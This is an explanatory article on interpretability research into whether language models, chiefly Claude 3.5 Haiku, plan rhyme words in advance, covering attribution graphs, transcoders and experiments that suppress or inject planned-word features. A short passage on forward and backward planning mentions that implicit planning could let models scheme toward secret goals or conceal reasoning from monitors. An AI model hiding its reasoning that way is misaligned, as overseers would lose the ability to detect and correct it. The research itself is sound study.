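# Suppressing and injecting planned rhyme words in language-model poetry

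## What would it mean for a language model to plan a rhyme?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in small pieces from left to right and never goes back to revise. This makes rhyming awkward, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier word and also finish a sentence the model is already partway through. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, therefore use rhyming couplets (two lines whose last words rhyme) to test the more general question of whether a model settles how a passage will end before writing it.

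Much of this work goes back to one example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it". In the second line, six words come before "rabbit". Researchers want to know whether the model already represented rabbits internally before it wrote "His", the first of those words, and whether that influenced the six words.

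### How a model writes a line

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the line break between the two lines of a couplet is also a token. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the carrot example, Lindsey and colleagues took the most probable token at every step. This gives the same line every time, so any change in the line must come from something the experimenter did.

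A language model passes text through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred, to compute the probabilities for the next token. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer updates that vector. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer.

A layer does its work in two steps. Attention moves information between positions: the model compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position it can see, and where the match is close, it brings over more of the "value" vector stored there. The feed-forward network, also known as the MLP, then works on each position separately and turns what has arrived into something new. Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what was there before, and the running sum has the name residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues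 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the general formula. For the hidden state after three layers it comes to

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the vector that entered the stack, and a and m are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network in each layer (the formula leaves out some rescaling between steps). The sum has a practical consequence. If layers communicate by adding vectors, an experimenter can add or subtract a vector too, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

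Attention in these models only goes backward, so the hidden states at the line break depend only on the first line. If those states contain information about rabbits, the model computed it from the prompt alone. Every word of the second line can draw on these states, so a plan held there could influence the whole line. The line break is therefore an obvious place to look for a plan.

The way language models are trained does not settle whether to expect them to plan. Next-token prediction can reward planning, because training scores the model at every position of a text, and a hidden state at the line break that makes "rabbit" easier to predict several tokens later improves the total score. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that during training the model always continues from the correct text, whatever it predicted itself. A model that fails to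 prepare for a later word is still given the correct words leading up to it, which may weaken the pressure to learn planning.

### Improvisation and planning

A model that improvises chooses the rhyme word only when it has to write it. Anthropic's researchers expected to find this in the carrot couplet. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, describes the mechanism they had in mind as two parallel paths at the end of the line, one favouring words that make sense and the other favouring words that rhyme. The model would choose "rabbit" because it does both. The risk of improvising is that the model may start a line that no rhyming word can sensibly finish. For example, "rabbit" fits after "His hunger was like a starving", but "habit" hardly does.

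A model that plans has the rhyme word, or a few candidates, before it begins the second line, and it chooses the rest of the line to lead up to that word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compare the two strategies for this same couplet in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Both strategies could produce the same line, so a reader can't tell from the poem which one the model used.

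Altering the model can show whether it plans a rhyme or improvises it. Suppose an experimenter removes whatever represents "rabbit" at the line break, before the model writes the second line. If the model improvises, the line should stay the same and end in "rabbit", because the model doesn't choose that word until just before writing it, and only a removal at that point would have an effect. If the model plans, the ending should change, along with some of the earlier words that prepared for "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues reported this second outcome for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose altered line ended in "habit".

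A null result is harder to interpret. The experimenter may have removed the wrong thing, or too little of it, and a model with two candidate words ready could use the other if one were removed. A change in the text isn't always evidence of planning either, because a strong enough disturbance will ruin the text whether or not the model was planning. Nainani and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which the altered model produces nonsense, even if the target word has disappeared.

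### Forward and backward planning

The predictions about the last word and about the words before it need not both hold, and the literature has separate names for the two abilities involved. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define forward planning as creating, at an early position, a representation that encodes properties of a "goal" token further on. Backward planning is using that representation to generate the tokens in between. They call the planning successful only if the early representation plays a causal part in producing the goal token and the tokens in between make the goal token more likely.

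Hanna and Ameisen put the causal demand into the definition itself. In their account a model plans only if it has an internal representation of some token or concept that does two things:

- It causes the model to write that token or concept at some point beyond the very next token (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the token or concept, meaning a context in which it fits (backward planning).

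A simple example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and "an" is correct only because "accountant" begins with a vowel sound. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", the model has planned backward across one word.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet the forward condition, but it probably doesn't meet the backward one. A model may well have a representation of Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably didn't help produce it. In the carrot couplet, a representation of "rabbit" at the line break would meet the forward condition by causing the last word, and the backward condition by influencing "like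 a starving".

The forward half is easier to satisfy, and in poetry it is easy to read too much into it. A model that improvises can still use attention to get the rhyme sound from the first line just before it writes the last word of the second. An experimenter who changes the sound stored at the end of the first line will then change that last word, even though the model never picked a word in advance. Maar and colleagues' definition would count this as forward planning, because a sound is a property of the goal token. The harder test is whether the words in between also change in a way that suits the new ending. Without that test, it is difficult to distinguish planning from retrieving the rhyme sound when it is needed.

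The planning discussed here stays in the model's hidden states. Maar and colleagues call it implicit, in contrast to explicit planning, where a model writes out its plan, for instance by listing steps before answering. Safety researchers care about implicit planning because, according to Hanna and Ameisen, it could allow models to scheme (work toward secret goals) without alerting external monitors. Nainani and colleagues add that it could let a model conceal its reasoning.

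### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Earlier studies of planning measured how much of a model's upcoming text could be predicted from its hidden states. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict tokens beyond the next one from single hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Their best method was more than 48% accurate at some layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on which token usually follows which. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes, small classifiers that predict facts about the text from a hidden state. From the prompt alone, their probes could predict traits of the whole answer, such as its length or which animal would appear in a story. They called this "response planning", but left open whether the representations influenced what the model then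 wrote.

Hanna and Ameisen object to that label. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from a hidden state, because they follow from the present number. Yet the model only has to add two each time, which requires no planning. They also cite earlier work showing that probes pick up information a network never uses. Similarly, a probe at the line break that correctly predicts a rhyme with "grab it" may only be detecting "grab it", since the rhyme can be inferred from that ending and the couplet form.

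*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a separate paper with a confusingly similar title, uses two terms to mark this difference. A position and layer hold a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can recover the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They may still not be a "causally active planning site", which requires that swapping in the hidden state from a run that targets another rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme.

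To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the text. They can change it in three main ways.

Features are directions in the model's activity, found using a trained dictionary, that are each active for one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". While the model runs, the experimenter can suppress the planned word by forcing its features down, or inject another word by forcing that word's features up.

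Experimenters add a steering vector to a hidden state to push the model's output in a chosen direction. To get theirs, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states over lines that end in one rhyme and subtract the average over lines that end in another.

Activation patching replaces a model's hidden state with one from a different prompt. For example, an experimenter could replace the state at the line break after "grab it" with the state after a line ending in "fright".

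Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check the claim about animals in stories. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. In Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, a probe on the prompt's last token identified the coming animal with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. This counts as planning by the standard of the earlier work. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's hidden states, at all layers, from one prompt to the other. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the model usually still produced the original animal. Patching had a larger effect on Llama-3 8B than on the other models.

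The patch covered only one position, so a model could still have got the same cues from the rest of the prompt. The test therefore cannot rule out a plan spread over several tokens, but the sentences show little sign of such a plan. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and the words before "fox" would fit a squirrel just as well.

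## How was a planned rhyme word found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Anthropic's researchers found the planned rhyme word while trying to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't plan ahead, according to the company's own account. Lindsey and colleagues write that they did not suspect planning features until they saw them. A probe would have been a poor tool for this discovery, because a researcher has to decide in advance what it should detect. The researcher would have had to collect many poems by the model and train a classifier to predict each line's last word from the model's activity before the line began, which is a lot of work for someone who doesn't already suspect a plan.

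The researchers traced the output token "rabbit" back to the activity inside the model that produced it. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published the same day, explains how to build one.

### Replacing neurons with features

A planned rhyme word is hard to trace through neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward networks, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes tracing difficult because one interpretable feature typically combines a huge number of neurons,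 each with its own non-linear response to its input.

Researchers addressed this problem with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from the same input, using features that are mostly inactive at any given moment. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

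A feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines what it responds to, and a threshold. If h is the hidden state at the feature's layer, its activation is

fᵢ = eᵢ · h if this exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The feature also has a decoder vector for each layer it can write to. To imitate the feed-forward output of layer 3, for example, the transcoder adds up what all the features in the first three layers write there:

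m̂₃ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ,₃

Here dᵢ,₃ is the decoder vector of feature i for layer 3, and m̂₃ is the estimate of the true output m₃.

Training jointly reduces the squared difference between the estimates and the true outputs, summed over all layers, and a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so using a few features strongly is penalized less than using many weakly. This sparsity makes most features interpretable. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages where it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

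The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by this measure it did not reproduce roughly a fifth of what the feed-forward networks computed.

Letting features write across layers makes the graphs much shorter. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a smaller model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. However, the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph does not show. If the real model works that way, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the right answer through a different mechanism.

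### A copy of the model for one prompt

Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which isn't a good enough copy on its own. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement model for an 18-layer research model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same token as the original only half the time.

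The researchers therefore build a "local replacement model", which is valid for a single prompt, and correct it in two ways.

The researchers first run the real model on the prompt and record the differences between the transcoder's estimates and the true feed-forward outputs. They add these differences back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node can influence features and the output, but nobody can interpret it or trace what caused it.

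They also freeze attention, so each position draws as much from each earlier one as it did when the real model read the prompt. They freeze normalisation, the rescaling of vectors between steps, in the same way.

With both corrections, the copy gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku on that prompt. Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the mathematics manageable, because everything between one feature and the next is then multiplication and addition, and the only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds.

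### How strong is an edge?

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. An edge from one node to another represents a direct effect. For a source feature s and a target feature t, its strength is

edge(s → t) = fₛ × w(s → t)

where fₛ is the activation of the source and w is the effect that one unit of the source has on the target. Written out, that effect is

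w(s → t) = Σ dₛ,ₖ · Jₖeₜ

The sum runs over the layers k that the source writes to before the target reads. The vector dₛ,ₖ is what the source writes at layer k, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix Jₖ represents the direct routes between them, which run either up the residual stream at one position or across to a later position through the frozen attention. It excludes routes through other features, because separate edges represent those.

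The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature activates if that total exceeds its threshold. The graph therefore accounts for all of a feature's activity on the prompt, although some of that activity may be attributed to error nodes.

A small example may help. All the numbers in it are invented, and real vectors are far longer. Suppose a feature for the sound "it" has an activation of 2 on the last word of the first line, and its decoder vector is (3, 1). Frozen attention carries half of this to the line break, where (1.5, 0.5) arrives per unit of activation. A "rabbit" feature at the line break has the encoder vector (0.8, −0.4). The effect per unit is then

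w = 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.0

and the edge is 2 × 1.0 = 2. Suppose also that a "carrot" feature contributes an edge of 1.5 and an error node one of −0.5. The total input to the "rabbit" feature is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. If its threshold is 2, it is active with a strength of 3. Without the sound feature its input would be only 1, and it would be inactive.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output over all possible paths. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, which gives the edge's share. In the invented example, the sizes are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, so the sound feature has a share of 0.5 in the "rabbit" feature. The strength of a path is the product of the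 shares along it. If the "rabbit" feature has a share of 0.4 in some later feature, and that feature has a share of 0.5 in the output, the path from the sound to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

If A is the table of all these shares, A² covers the paths of two steps, A³ the paths of three, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and ending up with something a person can read.

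The remaining graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

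Researchers have to group some features together, because a single feature is often narrower than the concept they care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A box labelled "rabbit" in a published diagram is a group of features that someone judged to belong together. That judgement leaves room for wishful thinking, which Lindsey and colleagues limited by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effect of any intervention.

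Reading a graph takes a trained person an hour or two. Outsiders cannot do this kind of analysis on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are private, but they can on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library for it. A transcoder must be trained first, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip.

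### The "rabbit" graph

For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model everything up to "His hunger was like a starving" and traced backward from its next token, "rabbit". Improvisation would have shown up as rhyme and meaning features meeting at "starving". Instead, an important part of the graph was at the newline position, the line break before the second line. The main path ran as follows:

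1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhyming with the sound "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline position.
3. Those word features fed a group of "say rabbit" features on "starving", the last token before the rhyme.
4. The "say rabbit" features raised the probability of the output "rabbit".

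The full graph also contains groups of features that promote earlier sounds in the candidate words, including one for words with the "ab" of "grab". One feature in the late layers lowers the probability of "rabbit" while raising those of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features of this kind adjust the model's confidence.

The word features at the line break seem to be the same kind that are active when the model reads the word "rabbit". They may therefore reflect only the subject of the poem rather than a planned rhyme, since the first line mentions a carrot and carrots suggest rabbits.

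The graph gives some reasons to doubt that. The "rabbit" features received input from the rhyme features, which have nothing to do with carrots. The graph also includes "habit", which fits the rhyme but not the subject. Lindsey and colleagues often find the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, as one might expect of a feature that tracks a text's topic, but these features were active only at the newline position. The carrot probably still helped, since the researchers think both meaning and rhyme determined the candidates.

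The evidence so far is about the last word. To see whether the candidates also influenced the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph, tracing backward from "like" in "His hunger was like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features appeared at the line break and promoted features for a comparison that ends in a noun, which are active before phrases such as "like a". On this reading, the model wrote "like" partly because a comparison would give "rabbit" a natural place at the end, which would be backward planning. Even someone who expected a plan for "rabbit" would have had little reason to look for it in features about comparisons.

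### How much of the model does the graph cover?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may have had no features for the words the model was planning, or that the model may not always plan.

If the transcoder never learned a feature for some rhyme word, a plan for that word would be absorbed into the error nodes, and the graph would look much as it would if there were no plan. Missed plans are quite plausible given how much the transcoder misses, especially for unusual words. But Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have had no plan in some cases, so "about half" should not be read as the rate at which it plans its rhymes.

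The carrot couplet is also a selected example. Across all the behaviours they studied, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They call these examples existence proofs. They think planning in poems is probably more widespread, but explicitly do not claim this.

A couplet suits the method well. Each graph explains one output token, and in a couplet the choice of token is obvious. The prompt is also short, which matters because the method had not been scaled beyond about a hundred tokens. It would be much harder to use this method to investigate whether a model plans the ending of a sonnet or an argument.

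The most serious gap concerns attention. Because the researchers freeze it, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the more interesting fact that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

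At the start of its main path, the "rabbit" graph shows the sound of "it" reaching the line break, but not how the model located the word that sets the rhyme. At the end, it shows information about "rabbit" moving from the line break to "starving", but not why the model retrieved it at that point. A plan might also influence a line by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to as it writes, and the graph would not show that effect at all.

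### Why the graph is still a hypothesis

The graph describes the local replacement model rather than Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. The two give the same output on this prompt, but only because the researchers added the replacement model's errors back in. The match is therefore no evidence that they work in the same way or would give the same output under other conditions.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the two models diverge by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. In their 18-layer research model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time in the real model and compared the measured effects on other features with the influences shown in the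 graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. A graph is therefore a useful guide to what to test, but any particular path in it could be wrong, especially a long one.

The remedy is to intervene on the features in the real model and see what it writes. Even then, suppressing one feature while keeping attention frozen will almost automatically weaken the features it feeds directly, because the edge and the experiment rely on the same vectors. Ameisen and colleagues therefore look for effects further along the path. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the model's output, which doesn't depend on how anyone labelled or grouped the features.

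## What happens when the planned word is suppressed or replaced?

The graph for the carrot couplet predicts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break help determine how the next line ends. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing those features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and examining what it wrote. They ran five experiments, four on the carrot couplet and one on 25 other poems.

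### How the researchers change a feature

To suppress a feature, Anthropic's researchers hold it at a negative multiple of its normal value, usually −10 times in the poem experiments. If a "rabbit" feature is active with a strength of 3, setting it to zero lowers its contribution to the residual stream by 3 units, while holding it at −30 lowers it by 33. The researchers often had to go below zero to change the output meaningfully, and they call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that their interventions affect only part of a mechanism. If other features also represent "rabbit", or if the transcoder misses some of the representation, they may have to change the known features a lot to outweigh the rest.

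Injecting a word means switching on a feature that the prompt does not activate. The "green" feature came from a separate poem, where it represented a planned word. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelled. An inactive feature has no normal value to multiply, so injection strength is a multiple of a maximum activation.

A cross-layer feature can write to many layers, so an experimenter who injects it risks counting its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the unaltered model, part of layer 3's output may be a response to layer 2. If the experimenter adds the feature's vector at layer 2, lets layer 3 respond, and then adds the vector at layer 3 as well, that part is added twice. The excess can become large over many layers.

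The researchers avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They first run the model on the unchanged prompt and record the output of each feed-forward network. Then they choose an intervention layer and calculate a new output for every layer k up to that point:

m′ₖ = mₖ + (f′ − f) dₖ

Here mₖ is the recorded output, f is the feature's normal activation, f′ is the target activation, and dₖ is what the feature writes to layer k per unit of activation. The researchers then run the model with these outputs held fixed. Its feed-forward networks respond to the change only after the intervention layer.

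The choice of layer matters. If it is too early, the experiment leaves out much of what the feature writes. If it is too late, the features that would have passed the change on can no longer react. The researchers typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect, so the published effects are probably nearer the maximum than the average. They normally freeze attention too, so the experiments, like the graph, can miss a plan that works by changing where the model attends. (When the model writes new words, the freeze can cover only the prompt, because there is no undisturbed pattern for words that don't exist yet.)

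Up to the intervention layer, constrained patching guarantees that the effects on other features match the graph. Beyond that layer, according to Lindsey and colleagues, the model's behavior can differ from the graph in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, and an indirect effect, which runs through several features, may not exist in the real model.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound, the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of their normal activity. This drop confirms very little, because the graph contains a direct edge from the sound features to the word features. But the model also wrote "jaguar" instead of "rabbit", which the method did not guarantee.

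Lindsey and colleagues print steering strengths inside the diagrams for three of the five experiments, but give none for the position sweep or the 25 poems. Two of the three also show baseline probabilities. The paper's running text gives neither strengths nor baselines, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, a later study of small open models, accordingly but mistakenly writes that the original work documents no strength.

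### Changing the last word

In the first experiment, the researchers fixed the second line as far as "His hunger was like a starving". They changed features at the line break and measured how likely the model was to finish the line in various ways. The diagram by Lindsey and colleagues gives these results:

| Change at the line break | Strength | Likeliest endings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
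| Suppress "rabbit" | −10 | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | −10 each | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | −15 each, +15 | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the "it" sound | −10 | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject "ee" | −10, +10 | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

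When "rabbit" is suppressed, "habit" becomes almost certain, although "like a starving habit" makes little sense. This is roughly what one would expect if the only other candidate took over the share that "rabbit" had. When both words are suppressed, the model's endings still include attempts at rhyme, such as "bandit" and the clumsy "crab, it", but no ending reaches 10%.

The last two rows separate sound from meaning. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme sound, the model chose animals that could be starving but whose names don't rhyme with "grab it". When they added an "ee" sound, it chose animals whose names end in that sound, such as "chimpanzee", though they hadn't injected that word. The model found a word that fitted both the new sound and the line so far, which would be hard to explain if the intervention had simply damaged the model.

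Before writing a line that ends in "rabbit", the model represents both "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one makes it use the other. Lindsey and colleagues consider it important that the model had alternatives, because a model that merely predicted its own output would not need to represent "habit".

The rows about words are better evidence of planning than the rows about sounds. Suppression at −10 could work like a ban, since a model that improvises might also settle on "habit" as the next best rhyme if something stopped it from writing "rabbit". But the ban would have to carry over from the line break to the end of the line, and an improvising model has no obvious reason to look for a word at the line break. It could well retrieve the rhyme sound from there, though, when it reaches "starving".

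The experiment can't show anything about the words in between, because the researchers had fixed them. Fixing them also explains why "green" did so poorly on its own. "Like a starving green" is hardly English, and in two of the three most likely endings the model put a noun before "green".

### Steering at every position

In the second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a strong enough injection of "green" affects the ending wherever it is applied, in which case success at the line break would not be evidence of a plan there. At each token of the prompt in turn, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". They found an effect only at the line break.

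The failure at "starving" is the most informative. That token comes immediately before the last word, so if the "green" feature made the model write "green" next, it should have worked best there. Instead, the feature seems to represent the word without immediately causing the model to write it, and it influences the ending only from the position where the plan had appeared in the graph.

Jacopin divides the result into three claims:

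- The intervention works at a single position.
- That position is the line break, rather than the token next to the rhyme word.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The second and third claims are the evidence for planning. The first is also compatible with improvisation, because an intervention right next to the rhyme word can bias the choice of that word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the sweep supports the first two claims, and the third is based on the observation that the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break.

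As Jacopin notes, these results come from one poem. The positions are also hard to compare. When the researchers steer at "carrot" or "hunger", they leave the original "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break unchanged, so "green" has to compete with them. When they steer at the line break, the same intervention suppresses those features. The sweep therefore shows that an existing plan has to be suppressed at the line break, but it is less clear whether a new plan can only be introduced there. Injecting "green" at each position after suppressing the old words at the line break would answer that question.

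### Changing the words before the rhyme

In the third experiment, the researchers gave the model more freedom by stopping the prompt at "His hunger was", before the word "like". Normally the model continues with "like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues report that with the "rabbit" features at −10, it wrote "a powerful habit".

The first experiment included the same suppression, but with "like a starving" already in place, and the resulting line made little sense. When the model could choose those words itself, it replaced them with words that suit "habit". This dependence on the plan was expected from the graph for "like", in which the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons.

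This is the first evidence from the real model for backward planning. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", "like a starving" disappeared, so that phrase probably depended on "rabbit". The result doesn't establish that "a powerful" depended on "habit". Without an animal to compare hunger to, the model might have continued with "a powerful" for reasons unrelated to "habit", and only then selected a rhyme that fitted. To rule this out, the researchers could have suppressed "habit" as well and checked whether "a powerful" also disappeared.

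The example is also a single line. Changes in the middle of a line aren't enough to establish backward planning in general. Hanna and Ameisen saw such changes when they steered Qwen3 models, yet concluded that the models lacked strong backward planning.

### Rewriting the whole line

For the fourth experiment, the researchers let the model write the entire second line. They repeated the six conditions of the first experiment and sampled 500 lines in each. Sampling means that the model draws each token at random according to its probability, so the lines vary. Lindsey and colleagues give these estimates for the last word:

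| Change at the line break | Strength | Likeliest last words |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | −10 | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | −10 each | it 30%; gift, bit, hit, lift and swift 1% each |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | −10 each, +5 | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" sound | −10 | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3%, lab 2%, ah 2% |
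| Suppress the "it" sound, inject "ee" | −10, +10 | glee 14%, see 5%; be, happy and free 3% each; bee 2% |

Even without intervention, only 22% of the lines end in "rabbit". The famous "starving rabbit" line is what the model writes when it always takes the most probable token, and the 81% in the first experiment applies only once the line already contains "like a starving". At the line break the model seems to have several candidates, and the words it then writes narrow them down, so it is too strong to say that the model "plans to end the line with rabbit".

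The table also complicates the best-known result, that suppressing "rabbit" produces "habit". Across 500 lines, suppression nearly eliminated "rabbit", but the share of lines ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, a larger drop than chance would readily produce with samples of this size. "It" gained the most, 10 points, and other endings took the rest of the lost share. The clean swap from "rabbit" to "habit" happens on the most probable path, or when most of the line is already fixed.

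Lines that end in "it" are hard to interpret. In "stab it" or "snag it", the word that corresponds to "grab" is the one before "it". Counting only the last words groups these lines together, although the model may have been aiming for different rhymes.

The effect of suppressing the rhyme sound depended on how much of the line was fixed. With the line fixed up to "starving", the model dropped the rhyme and named a jaguar. With the whole line free, its most likely endings included "blabber", "grabber" and "lab", which echo the "grab" in "grab it", so it apparently switched to the other sound available in the first line. Injecting "ee" produced no single favourite, but the six most likely words all end in that sound. Of all the interventions, this one comes closest to changing the rhyme scheme while leaving the choice of word to the model.

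The strongest result is "green", at 73%. In the first experiment, the researchers injected "green" three times as strongly, but the three likeliest endings that contained it added up to only 41%. The weaker injection had more effect when the model could arrange the line around the word. This is what backward planning predicts, but it isn't proof, because a model with a steady tendency to write "green" would also have more chances to use the word in a line of its own than after "like a starving".

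The sample lines partly support that second reading. The diagram shows four lines from this condition that end in "sheen" or "red", and all four also contain "green", as in "delighted by its orange-green sheen". The injection therefore makes the model write about green things as well as plan to end on the word. But if it only made the model write about green things, the word would appear at various points in the line, and nearly three quarters of the lines end with it.

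The intervention also seems to affect how lines begin, which has no obvious connection to rhyme. All six lines printed for the condition with both words suppressed start with a lower-case "de" ("delighted" twice, then "debating", "delicious", "delightful" and "debated"). Three of the six lines in the "green" condition do too, and the other three also start in lower case. The unaltered lines all begin with a capital letter and have varied openings. The hidden state at the line break also produces the first token of the new line, so a strong change there affects that token directly. Some of the differences between altered and unaltered lines may come from this disturbance rather than from a new plan.

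The lines mostly remain sensible, and each intervention changes the endings differently. Simple damage to the model's computation would not explain why one intervention produces "glee" and another "grabber". The couplet experiments had no control in which the researchers changed an unrelated feature equally strongly, so they don't show how much of the rewriting any disturbance at the line break would cause.

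### "Rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems

In the last experiment, Lindsey and colleagues went beyond the carrot couplet and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure is quite uncertain because the sample is small, and the paper doesn't break it down by word.

The researchers print four of the poems as examples of success, each with one line for "green" and one for "rabbit". None of the eight altered lines rhymes. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, the model normally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Anthropic acknowledges that injecting "green" into the carrot couplet also produced a line that made sense but no longer rhymed.

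In the graph for the carrot couplet, the rhyme sound activates candidate words, which then influence the line. Injecting a word skips the first step. The test therefore shows that a word placed at the line break can determine how the line ends, even when it breaks the rhyme scheme, but it does not show how the model finds a rhyming word.

The injection result also doesn't show that the model had its own plan in each poem. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated, yet the injection worked in 70% of cases. Unless the transcoder missed the other plans, the model may be able to use a plan injected at the line break even in poems where it would not have made one.

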